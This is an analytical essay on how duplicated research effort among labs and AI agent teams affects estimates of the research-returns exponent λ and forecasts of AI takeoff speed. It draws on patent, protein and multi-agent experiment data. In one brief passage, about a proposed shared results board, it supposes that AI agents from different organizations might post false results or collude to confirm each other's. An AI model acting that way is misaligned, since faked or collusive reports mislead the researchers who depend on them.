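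The 39% is the average share of US patent applications that failed between 1966 and 2011, all of which the model counts as duplication. Gabrovski chose m so that the model would match the 61% that succeeded, and in the model the patent office refuses an application only when another firm has made the same innovation at the same time. Real examiners refuse patents for many other reasons, such as an invention being too obvious or the applicant not explaining it fully enough.

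Gabrovski acknowledges this problem, and also that many firms don't use patents. As an alternative, he chooses m to match published estimates of the return on research spending, which are mostly between 20% and 40%. This gives values of m from 0.65 to 1.80, so by the formula above, 26% to 54% of innovations would be wasted. These figures don't rely on the patent data, but they still depend on the assumption that firms choose blindly. The journal version, *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2023), includes the theory but not the calibration.

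In this model, ideas that every firm misses reduce growth much more than ideas that several firms find. If firms could see one another's choices and spread out, the wasted share would fall only from 39% to 31%, because firms would still knowingly compete for the same patents. But growth would rise from 1.75% a year to 2.65%, because no project would go untried.

Gabrovski also finds that a planner who could set the number of firms, but not tell them what to work on, would choose more firms than the market provides, even though the wasted share would rise to 52%. The extra firms would repeat a lot of work, but they would also reach projects that nobody would otherwise have tried. As in Scherer's game of darts, there can be too little research even when much of it is repeated.

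The 2023 version also considers innovations protected by secrecy, which is how AI labs mostly protect their findings. If firms that make the same innovation share the profits, they have as strong an incentive to crowd into the same research as they do under patents. If they instead compete on price until no profit is left, a firm earns money only when no other firm has made the same innovation, and the incentive to crowd disappears. Labs with similar models compete on price, though probably not until all the profit is gone.

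### Why estimates of λ say little about duplication

Gabrovski's model also implies a value for λ, the exponent that says how much faster progress goes with more researchers. If the number of firms doubles while the pool of projects stays the same, the number of different innovations grows by a factor of:

(1 − e^(−2m)) / (1 − e^(−m)) = 1 + e^(−m)

Doubling the number of firms increases innovations by a percentage equal to the share of projects that nobody was trying before. With 34% untried, innovations rise by 34%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.42. With the alternative values of m, λ would be between 0.22 and 0.61. These numbers follow from Gabrovski's formulas, but he does not report them.

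In this calculation, only duplication lowers λ. Economists who estimate λ from data can't isolate duplication, and they struggle to estimate λ at all, because they can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. They could learn more from sudden jumps in the number of researchers, but these are rare and tend to coincide with wars or other upheavals.

Jones and Williams calibrated a growth model, with duplication as one of several forces, to examine whether the United States does too much research. They found that the economy usually does too little research, except when duplication is strong and interest rates are high. This conclusion is useful because it holds for many values of λ, the duplication parameter, but that also means it does little to show which value is right.

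A low λ can also arise with little duplication. Suppose a field doubles its researchers and progress speeds up by only 41%, so λ is 0.5. If the newcomers are 75% as productive as the existing staff, the field has 1.75 times its old capacity. If the larger group also loses 10% of everyone's time to extra meetings and management, capacity falls to about 1.58 times. Repeated work then has to waste only about 10% of that capacity to bring the gain down to 41%. If the newcomers were as productive as the existing staff and coordination took no extra time, repeated work would have to waste 29%. Both cases give the same λ, but the second has nearly three times as much duplication.

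### Gains from a rival's research

A company's research can help other firms that use similar technology, because they learn from it, and hurt firms that sell to the same customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring how close companies were in technology and in their markets, and found that the gains were larger than the losses. Their study is the source of the estimate that innovation returns about twice as much to society as to the innovator.

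The result is good evidence against the claim that rivalry wastes most of what companies spend on research. It is much weaker evidence about duplication, because a company could gain much from its rivals' findings and still repeat half of their failed experiments. The gains also depend on how easily knowledge spreads. Many companies reveal a lot about their methods in patents, whereas the leading AI labs try to reveal as little as they can.

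### A range for AI labs

The protein data are a starting point because they record finished work from both sides of a race. Applying them to AI requires allowing for how long findings stay secret and how crowded the field is.

In Gabrovski's formula, a duplicated share of 2.5% means m is about 0.05. Structures stay hidden for two to six months. If the average is four months and teams keep arriving at the same rate, keeping findings secret for a year would triple m, and keeping them secret for two years would raise it sixfold.

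Important problems also attract more teams. According to Clancy, the protein group with the most submissions in Hill and Stein's data had nearly 50 times as many as the median group. He considers a scenario in which important papers have a 10% chance of being scooped each year, compared with 2% to 3% for ordinary ones. The last column of the table therefore assumes four times as much crowding.

| Time findings stay secret | Duplicated share, ordinary problems | Duplicated share, problems four times as crowded |
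|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5% | 9% |
| 12 months | 7% | 25% |
| 24 months | 14% | 42% |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for AI. Together with the 13% to 40% from repeated protein structures and the 26% to 54% from Gabrovski's alternative calibration, they suggest that the duplicated share of research at frontier labs could be anywhere from a few percent to about half. The share would be near the low end only if findings leaked within months and the labs worked on many different problems. Since the labs have become more secretive and want many of the same improvements, the middle of the range seems more likely than the bottom.

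Even this wide range may be wrong for AI. A protein has one correct structure, so two teams that solve it have done the same thing, while two labs can improve a training method in different ways and both learn something. That would make the true share lower. But the table also assumes that teams choose projects independently, and labs that share staff and hunches will choose the same ones more often, which would make the share higher.

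As in the five-lab model, these figures are shares of findings, not of spending. The duplicated share of spending could be much higher if labs mostly repeat the large tests that show whether a method works at full scale.

None of these studies measured how often two groups had failed at the same thing. This is the biggest gap, because most of what an AI lab tries probably fails. The Protein Data Bank has no entries for crystals that never grew, and the patent office receives no applications for inventions that did not work.

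## Whether AI researchers would duplicate less than human ones

The measurements from science and patents are all of human researchers. During takeoff, AI systems would do most of the research, and a lab could run thousands of copies of one model. Those copies might repeat each other's work less than people do because they can share everything they learn, or they might repeat it more because they tend to produce the same ideas.

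### Adding researchers who are just as able

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the growth equation to ask how fast technology as a whole would advance if AI systems joined the research workforce. They set λ at 0.75, as Bloom and colleagues do, so 100 times the research effort over a year speeds up research about 30-fold. They call this a conservative estimate and name accidental duplication as the most obvious reason the speedup is less than 100-fold.

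MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that λ would be closer to 1 for AI. They cite a 2024 paper in which Ekerdt and Wu argue that around half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect comes from a decline in researchers' average ability as a field grows. The most able people tend to go into research first, so newcomers are on average less able than the people already there. AI labs would not have this problem, because every copy of a model is equally able.

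If constant ability raised λ halfway from 0.75 to 1, to about 0.88, 100 times the effort would speed up research about 56-fold. But equally able copies can still run the same experiments. If they think more alike than people do, the extra duplication could lower λ by more than constant ability raises it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favorable rule, for which they credit Trammell. Researchers would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, and each further increase in their number would then help less. The growth equation becomes:

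(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × ln(S)

Here S is the number of researchers, in units that make λ equal to 0.75 at today's workforce, and λ falls as the workforce grows. The table compares the two rules, ignoring the growing difficulty of finding improvements. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate only the logarithmic result for a ten-million-fold increase, and the other numbers follow from the formulas.

| Increase in researchers | Speedup if λ stays at 0.75 | Speedup under the logarithmic rule | λ at that size under the logarithmic rule |
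|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.28 |
| 100-fold | 32 | 4.5 | 0.17 |
| 10-million-fold | 178,000 | 13 | 0.06 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They concede that the case for this is no longer clear under the logarithmic rule, especially if improvements also get harder to find.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell goes further and argues that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer: the research inputs themselves, or what he calls "parallelization technology", the methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. He gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. In symbols, the simplest version of his rule is:

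Effective research input = min(R, P)

R is the research input available, and P is the most that current methods can put to use at once.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and could make use of 50,000. If automation raises the number to a million, the last 950,000 add nothing until the methods improve. With λ at 0.75, progress at first becomes about 19 times as fast, instead of the 178 times it would reach if all million could contribute.

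What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling, P, rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as research input. The standard models then give the right answer.
- It rises more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly than the standard models imply.
- It rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

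In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out a self-sustaining acceleration, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He thinks that in the past, fields usually ran short of researchers before reaching the ceiling. If so, forecasters can learn little from the historical record about where the ceiling is, which weakens the view that their forecasts already account for duplication.

Duplication is one reason for a ceiling, and another is what Trammell calls serial depth. A training run is a long chain of calculations, each of which depends on the result of the one before. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but finishing each one sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips. A lab couldn't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion)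 models to test.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, measured a related delay on a small scale. Their team of AI agents tries to improve a program that trains a small language model in five minutes. The team completed experiments 1.52 times as fast with two chips as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. The gain was smaller than the increase in chips because the agents took just as long to think about each experiment. Duplication played no part in this shortfall, but someone who saw only the speeds might infer a λ of about 0.6 and blame duplication.

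### Easy to coordinate, but alike

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with the same knowledge as an existing one, and that copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. Raising it further would itself take research.

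Shared logs should help most with failed experiments. People rarely write up their failures for colleagues, but software can easily record every test an agent runs.

However, copies of one model have much the same biases. Trammell thinks one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. If 100 copies each have a 5% chance of solving a problem, and half the time they all try the same approach, they are equivalent to about 14 independent attempts. A thousand copies would be equivalent to no more than 15.

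A shared log does little about this. It can stop an agent from repeating a test that another has finished, but if all the agents draw the same conclusion from the log, they will all choose the same test next. Trammell says AI teams are much less varied than human ones today, but he thinks developers could eventually make them more varied, because neural networks are easier to modify than brains.

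### What teams of AI agents have done

Gao and colleagues tested how much AI agents gain from seeing each other's work. Their full system has six agents that run experiments and three that propose them. All nine can read a common log, a list of dead ends and a forum where they criticize one another's plans. In a comparison on four tasks, Gao and colleagues removed all three so that each agent worked alone, and the isolated agents did worse than the full system on every task. Gao and colleagues suggest that agents without a shared record may duplicate work or settle on incompatible solutions, but the scores don't measure how much of the loss came from duplication.

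The harm from working alone varied by task. Scores fell from 0.924 to 0.435 on a problem in cell biology, but only from 0.867 to 0.853 on predicting which drugs block a protein called hERG. On the small language model task, where a lower score is better, the full system reached 0.9777 and the isolated agents 0.9833. Agents that shared everything but had to stay in fixed teams also ended at 0.9833, so sharing alone did not improve the final score on that task.

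A list of failures does not supply new ideas. Gao and colleagues gave a single agent the team's best program and its list of dead ends, and the agent found no improvements in 100 experiments. The team found seven in 93 experiments, and the single agent had never proposed the first of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the team also did more reasoning per experiment.

Agents can repeat each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents worked on libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents had each built the same two features. They built the first before either could see the other's attempt. One agent had announced that it was working on the second, but the other would have known only if it had gone back to read the right note. The system recorded both repeats as improvements because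 it compared each with its own starting point rather than with the best version so far. These two cases, from a run of 290 attempts, do not show how often agents duplicate work.

Assigning agents different jobs seems to help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had groups of four agents try to make programs for graphics chips run faster, either working separately, sharing experience, or sharing experience with assigned roles. It tested two AI models on four problems each, and the agents produced a working program in seven of the eight cases. Sharing experience beat working separately on all four problems with the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two of the remaining three with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Sharing combined with assigned roles gave the best result in all seven cases. The comparison did not measure how varied the agents' ideas were, so the roles may have helped for some other reason.

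What agents share also matters. *Learning to Share* (2026) found that teams of AI assistants finished everyday tasks sooner when a trained controller chose which information to pass on. Simpler sharing did not save as much time. The study did not test research tasks. Even one agent can repeat itself if it explores several branches of a problem and keeps separate notes on each, so *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) recommends a memory shared by all the branches.

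### When memory gets in the way

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that keeping records of past work can hold agents back. They gave the same budget to one agent, to four agents that worked separately, and to four that could see each other's solutions. Three times during each run, the communicating team discarded all its notes and past attempts and restarted from its best solution. The table shows the average best result from three runs.

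| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Communicating team with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (higher is better) | 795,000 | 964,000 | 1,103,000 |
| Program for a simulated chip, in clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Route-finding puzzle (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

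Four separate agents beat one on three of the tasks, even though each had a quarter of the single agent's budget. They did no better on the language model task. This is consistent with the case for parallel attempts, but it doesn't show how much four agents would gain over one if each had a full budget.

The agents made smaller changes and reasoned less as their notes grew. On the chip task, one agent said it had reached the "practical limit" at 1,710 cycles, but it later got to 1,644, and the team with restarts got to 1,077. In a separate test on the programming contest, Tan and colleagues let a communicating team that had stopped making progress continue either with or without its notes. It gained 1.4% when it kept them and 9.2% when it discarded them, though the second figure varied a lot between runs.

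Labs that automate research may therefore face a trade-off. An agent with a full record of failures won't repeat them, but it may also be less willing to try something bold. Tan and colleagues use restarts to get fresh ideas, even though some work is repeated. A lab could perhaps do better by having software check proposals against the record of failures while the agents start without seeing it.

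Agents also settle on similar methods over time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of AI agents looked for training methods that would correct known flaws in a model's behavior. The study sorted each team's ideas into seven to ten families of methods and measured how evenly they were spread, where 1 means an equal number in every family. Evenness stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly. With eight families, a score of 0.5 is about as varied as an equal split among three. The teams achieved about 80% of their final improvement in the first quarter of the run, before they had converged. But the later slowdown could also have come from the easy gains being found first, and a team that has found the best method is right to stick with it.

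### Measuring how progress scales

Teams of four or nine agents can't show what thousands would do. Tan and colleagues cite work by Yang and others on larger groups, in which each additional agent of the same kind contributed less because the agents' outputs were so alike. They also cite a study by Park and others in which teams that communicated outperformed agents working separately, provided the teams had clear feedback and enough computing power.

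Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Running the test again with better coordination tools would show how much larger the groups could be before this happened.

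The main difficulty is separating the effect of duplication from that of improvements getting harder to find. A large group soon uses up the easy improvements, so its progress slows even if no two agents do the same thing. One solution is to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score. If ten agents reach it four times as fast as one, λ is about 0.6 over that range. Researchers could then use logs of what every agent tried to determine how much of the shortfall from a tenfold speedup came from repeated work.

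The results might not carry over to real labs. Agents that all edit the same short program to improve the same score are more likely to duplicate work than researchers who work on many parts of a model. A method that helps in five minutes of training also may not help in a frontier run. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an online post, argues that today's agents can't automate all of AI research, so their returns will diminish regardless of what happens with later systems that can. This is a good reason not to use such tests to predict whether progress will accelerate. It matters less for measuring how often agents repeat each other, although future systems might be more varied or better coordinated.

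### Inside one lab and between labs

In all these experiments, one organization ran every agent and could decide what they shared. No lab has that control over its rivals' agents. A lab can stop its own agents from repeating each other by giving them a perfect common memory, but they can still repeat any work its rivals keep secret.

Better coordination inside each lab could increase duplication between labs. In the earlier model with invented numbers, five labs each make 30 of the 100 findings within reach, and together they make 83 different ones. If shared memory let each lab make 36 findings with the same resources, together they would make 89 different ones. Each lab's output would rise by 20% but the field's by only 7%, and the share of findings that are duplicates would rise from 45% to 50%. The field would gain more if better research also brought new findings within reach.

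AI systems at different labs may also propose similar ideas. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), language models suggested research directions to 24 researchers. Twice, two researchers got much the same idea, so 2 of the 24 suggestions, or 8%, were repeats. Both pairs had been steered toward a popular topic in medical imaging. According to the study, this happens when the models have only a rough description of each researcher. Frontier labs would use their own models and private results, which should make their ideas differ more, but they also want many of the same improvements.

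Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, note that most research on teams of AI scientists assumes a single owner. They warn that many agents working without a way to share results may repeat the same experiments many times and waste a lot of computing power. They propose a common board where agents from different organizations post their models, settings and results. When one agent reproduces another's result, both earn a reward, which gives the original agent a reason to explain its work properly.

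Oyama and colleagues have not yet tested the idea. Agents might post false results or collude to confirm each other's. A frontier lab would also have to value the reward more than its lead over rivals, and none of the leading labs has an obvious reason to.

### If findings no longer travel with staff

Labs have few ways to learn about each other's failures, and one of them is researchers changing jobs. Trammell lists AI researchers' presumed inability to leave and start competitors as an advantage, and says some growth models suggest this would speed up technology a great deal. It is a disadvantage for avoiding duplication between labs, because AI researchers that stay at one lab don't bring knowledge of its failures to rivals.

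Automation could also give labs less reason to publish. Human researchers need publications to build a career, so a lab that wants to hire them has a reason to let them publish. That reason wouldn't apply to AI systems, which have no careers to build.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose findings reach a rival at random times, after 12 months on average, and that this would rise to 24 months if staff stopped moving. As before, the rival would need 24 months on average to make a finding itself, or 4 months if AI made research six times as fast. The table gives the chance that the rival repeats the work before it hears of the result.

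| Average time for a finding to spread | Rival needs 24 months | Rival needs 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 33% | 75% |
| 24 months | 50% | 86% |

In this example, faster research increases duplication more than the loss of staff movement between labs does. Even if people kept changing jobs as often as they do now, the news they brought would usually arrive too late to prevent duplicated work.

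Automation might also create new ways for research to leak. A researcher who leaves a lab today remembers only some of what colleagues tried, but an automated lab would have one searchable record of every experiment. Anyone who stole it would learn about all the failures at once. A lab that fears theft may let each agent see only part of the record, but then its agents would start repeating each other's experiments again.

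The people who supervise AI researchers could still move between labs. There might be far fewer of them than there are researchers now, but each would know the results of many more experiments than a researcher does now.

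## What duplication does to effective research labor in takeoff models

Takeoff models usually combine all research into a single total, without separate labs that could repeat or share findings. The total represents the whole world's research in some models and one lab's research in others. Several models combine one lab's staff with the whole field's rate of progress, which works as long as the lab keeps learning from its rivals as it did before.

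### Whose research the models count

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of all mental work, weighted by economic value, to all of it. Davidson's best guess, in Open Philanthropy's published summary, is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the resulting forecast as about three years. The main text, *Takeoff speeds report*, measures takeoff by the collective abilities of all AI systems and by world GDP, neither of which depends on which lab owns the systems.

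Epoch AI's *GATE* works similarly. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which also reviews earlier forecasts, both models divide AI research into many tasks. They calculate total research input from the share of tasks AI can do and the available computing power, then use a growth equation to convert that input into better software. *GATE* puts research spending at $5 billion a year, about what OpenAI alone spent on R&D computing in 2024. That is too low if the figure is meant to cover every lab, but the constant θ absorbs the error, as it does a steady rate of duplication.

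Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, models a single lab that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. But the rate of progress that these systems speed up is the whole field's. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after training, and then to three because a more capable model helps research more than extra copies of an old one. Their estimate of the returns to research also comes from a whole field, computer vision.

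The AI Futures forecast follows one "AGI project". It estimates when AI could replace the project's coding staff, and then when AI could match the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The first date depends on extending a trend across labs in the length of task that the best models complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures that length in human working time.

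In Cunningham and colleagues' model, output can stand for a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue, and their numbers come from both levels. They estimate the returns to research at 1, because algorithms across the field become about three times as efficient each year while frontier labs' staff and the supply of AI chips also roughly triple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also mixes the two levels. It models one developer that divides its researchers and chips among tasks, but takes the growth in research labor from frontier labs' staff numbers and its main efficiency figure from the prices of open-weight models.

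Applying the field's pace to one lab can be reasonable, because the best model at any moment belongs to a single lab and already reflects what that lab has learned from others. The field's pace would also fit a lab that learned nothing from its rivals if every lab made every finding itself, since each would then know as much as all of them together. The method is inaccurate for a lab that gets much of its progress from rivals' findings and then loses access to them.

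### How labor turns into speed

Davidson and Houlden use the standard growth equation, in which the pace rises with research input I to the power λ. They divide that input into labor and experiment compute:

I = L^α × K^(1−α)

Davidson and Houlden set α (alpha), the weight on research labor, at 0.5 and λ (lambda), the exponent that discounts parallel labor, at 0.6. If experiment compute stays fixed, the pace of progress is then proportional to L^(0.5 × 0.6), or L^0.3, where L is research labor. Doubling the labor raises the pace by only 23%, and doubling the pace takes ten times the labor.

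They say they know of no good evidence for λ, so they try values from 0.15 to 0.6 for the exponent on labor, which they call p.

With computing power fixed, the returns to research count only labor, so r = αλ/β. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, which corresponds to a β of 0.25. Once AI does all the research, the time needed to double software quality changes like this:

Next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

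Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, whatever the value of p. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. If r is 0.8 and p is unchanged, each doubling takes 5.3% more time than the last.

The exponent p determines how quickly the pace changes. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that automation at first makes software progress eight times as fast, which would shorten the doubling time from three months to about 11 days. The table shows how long the pace would then take to double if r stayed at 1.2.

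| Exponent on labor (p) | Change in each doubling time | Time until the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.7% shorter | 10.9 months |
| 0.3 | 3.4% shorter | 5.5 months |
| 0.6 | 6.7% shorter | 2.8 months |

These times are a little too short because the formula leaves out Davidson and Houlden's limit on how good software can get. In the full model, r falls as software approaches that limit, and progress eventually slows.

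### If the labs stopped repeating each other

In the five-lab model, the duplicated share is 45%, so about 55% of the labs' findings are new. If the labs put all the duplicated effort into new work of the same difficulty, their non-duplicated labor would rise by a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With an exponent of 0.3 on labor, the pace of progress would rise by a factor of 1.8^0.3, or about 1.2.

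Avoiding repeats would also free experiment compute. The gain depends on what λ applies to, and Davidson and Houlden use it in two ways. In the growth equation, λ applies to labor and compute together, so freeing both would raise the pace by a factor of 1.8^0.6, or 1.4. When they estimate the first effect of automation, they apply λ only to researchers working in parallel, and compute keeps its full weight of 0.5. The exponents on labor and compute then add up to 0.8, which gives a factor of 1.8^0.8, or 1.6. The higher figure is right if running more experiments at once doesn't make each extra one less useful.

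The next table repeats the calculation for other cases of the five-lab model. The 18% is for the case where each lab makes a tenth of the findings within reach, and the 62% is for the case where labs keep their findings secret for two years instead of one.

| Duplicated share | Increase in non-repeating work | Increase in pace if only labor is freed | Increase in pace if compute is freed too |
|---|---|---|---|
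| 18% | 1.2 times | 1.06 times | 1.13 to 1.17 times |
| 45% | 1.8 times | 1.19 times | 1.42 to 1.60 times |
| 62% | 2.6 times | 1.34 times | 1.78 to 2.16 times |

These figures may count duplication twice, because duplication is one reason λ is below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives it as the only reason, saying that when λ is below 1, "parallel research effort duplicates itself". If duplication were the only reason, labor that repeated nothing would need no λ discount. Freeing labor alone would then raise the pace by a factor of 1.8^0.5, or about 1.3, and freeing compute as well would raise it by the full 1.8.

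A forecaster who cut the number of researchers by 45% to allow for duplicated work, and then applied a λ of 0.6, would subtract some of the same loss twice. This would make progress look too slow. Double counting also makes the gain from ending duplication look too small.

The calculation also assumes that labor can partly make up for a shortage of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case in which labor mostly can't replace compute, so a growing supply of AI researchers eventually has too few chips to test its ideas. In that case, or if the field had reached Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers, labor freed by avoiding duplication would add almost nothing to progress. Freed chips would add much more. If compute were the only limit and extra experiments stayed as useful as before, avoiding all duplication would multiply the pace of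 progress by 1.8.

### One lab on its own

A single lab in the five-lab model has a fifth of the research labor but makes 30 of the 83 different findings, or 36%, which is the inverse of the 2.8-fold gain from pooling. With no duplication, the lab would make a fifth of the findings. The figure is 24% when the duplicated share is 18%, and 52% when it is 62%. The more the labs repeat each other, the less each one loses by working alone, because more of its rivals' findings are ones it would have made anyway.

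Heavy duplication therefore makes the length of a lone lab's takeoff closer to the whole field's than its share of staff suggests. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a takeoff that starts at half the speed takes twice as long. If takeoff would last 12 months at the field's pace, a lab that progressed at 36% of that pace would need 33 months. An estimate based on the lab's share of staff would be 60 months.

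The 36% figure is probably too low for this purpose. Davidson and Houlden start from the progress visible in actual models, and no lab's model uses all 83 findings. A model that uses 30 of them is closer to the best existing model than to an imaginary one that uses all 83.

The growth equation gives nearly the same answer without modeling duplication explicitly. With a λ of 0.6, a fifth of the labor and a fifth of the compute produce 0.2^0.6, or 38%, of the field's pace. Duplication on the scale of the five-lab model would therefore be enough to explain a λ of about 0.6, even if less able recruits and delayed experiments contributed nothing. The numbers are invented or guessed, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that duplication is the cause. But a forecaster who used this λ and then subtracted duplication separately could easily count the same loss twice.

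### How this compares with the effect of automation

Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up from automation runs from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They considered several estimates:

- Five AI researchers, asked how much full automation would speed up AI progress, gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast.
- When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied 28 times.
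- Other researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power they would work 40% more slowly, from which the forecasting project AI 2027 calculated a speed-up of 21 times.
- The growth equation gives 15 times.

In the last of these, thirty times as many researchers raise the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Researchers who think 30 times as fast raise it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because speeding up researchers avoids the losses from adding more of them. Multiplying the two gives 15. If λ were 1, the extra researchers would also contribute 5.5, and the total would be 30. All the losses that λ represents, including duplication, therefore cut the initial speed-up in half.

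A factor of two is small next to a range from 2 to 32, which spans four doublings. Ending the 45% duplication in the five-lab model would amount to a quarter of a doubling if it freed only labor, and about two-thirds of a doubling if it freed compute and the higher estimate of 1.6 is right.

Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling within their range as equally likely, which gives a 42% chance that the initial speed-up is more than tenfold. If all duplication between labs then ended, the chance that progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now would rise to 48% with the 1.2-fold gain and to 59% with the 1.6-fold gain. That change would matter to a forecaster, but it would not settle a disagreement between forecasts of a 3-fold and a 20-fold speed-up.

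*Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, an online comment on Davidson's 2023 model, tested a more extreme change, lowering the model's exponent for parallel research from 0.7 to 0.1. This delayed full automation by about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings, which had put it in 2040, and by two years under his aggressive settings, which had put it in 2027. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many researchers would raise the pace by only 26%. No plausible amount of duplication between a handful of labs would have so large an effect. Davidson's dates are also out of date. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating his model for faster growth in computing power and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

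Whether progress accelerates at all depends more on other unknowns than on duplication. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. Learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about this result, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Duplication is not one of the inputs, because a constant duplicated share doesn't change the ratios the result depends on.

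### When duplication would matter most

A model fitted to past progress already reflects the duplication of those years, so it is least accurate when the amount of sharing suddenly changes. Sharing could rise if labs pooled their work under a government project, or fall if they stopped staff from moving to rivals for fear of leaks. If the labs in the five-lab model kept findings secret for two years instead of one, the duplicated share would rise from 45% to 62%. Their combined progress would slow by 11% if the added duplication wasted only labor, and by 20% to 26% if it also wasted compute.

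Pooling research would prevent future duplication and also give each lab the findings it had missed. If those findings were enough to double the quality of a lab's software, they would save it three months of research at the recent pace, but only 11 days at eight times that pace. A lab would therefore gain far more time by pooling before takeoff than during it.

Sharing could also fall behind the pace of research without any change in policy. In the earlier example where AI makes research six times as fast but findings still take four months to spread, the duplicated share among five labs rises from 38% to 72%. Each lab would make six times as many findings, but the number of distinct findings would be only 2.7 times as high. In these examples, this loss is bigger than any caused by the labs' present duplication, and historical data would not include it. But the numbers are invented, and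 AI might help labs learn from each other faster, for example by working out a rival's methods from its products.

Better research taste could also increase duplication. In the AI Futures model, taste is the main source of acceleration after AI takes over coding. Within one project, an AI with better taste wastes fewer experiments. But systems at several labs with excellent taste and similar information may all choose the same experiments.

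Rising duplication could stop progress from accelerating, not just slow it by a fixed amount. Davidson and Houlden hold r steady when they try different exponents, because past data constrain r more tightly than λ. A lower guess for λ therefore comes with a lower guess for β. But if labs repeated more of each other's work as their AI workforces grew, λ would fall and β would not. With Davidson and Houlden's other numbers unchanged, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower r from 1.2 to 1, and progress would stop accelerating.

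That applies to the labs' combined progress. A single lab's takeoff depends on whether its own AI systems repeat each other's work, which the lab can try to reduce, and rivals can't slow it down by rediscovering what it already knows.

A lab can still suffer if it loses access to its rivals' findings, especially if it is behind. Epoch AI calls research costs the main reason that AI companies are not yet profitable, so a follower saves a lot of money by picking up the leaders' findings. If the leaders became much more secretive, or a government barred the follower from hiring their staff, it would have to pay for that research itself. The loss would depend on how much of their research it already duplicated, and would be small if it was already making most of their findings itself.

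Being cut off from other labs' findings matters much less for a lab that automates its research well before the others. If all five labs' combined pace is 1, a single lab working alone has a pace of 0.36, and an eightfold speed-up raises that to 2.9. The other four labs together have a pace of 0.91, so the leader would progress only about a third faster even if it learned everything they found and none of it repeated its own work.
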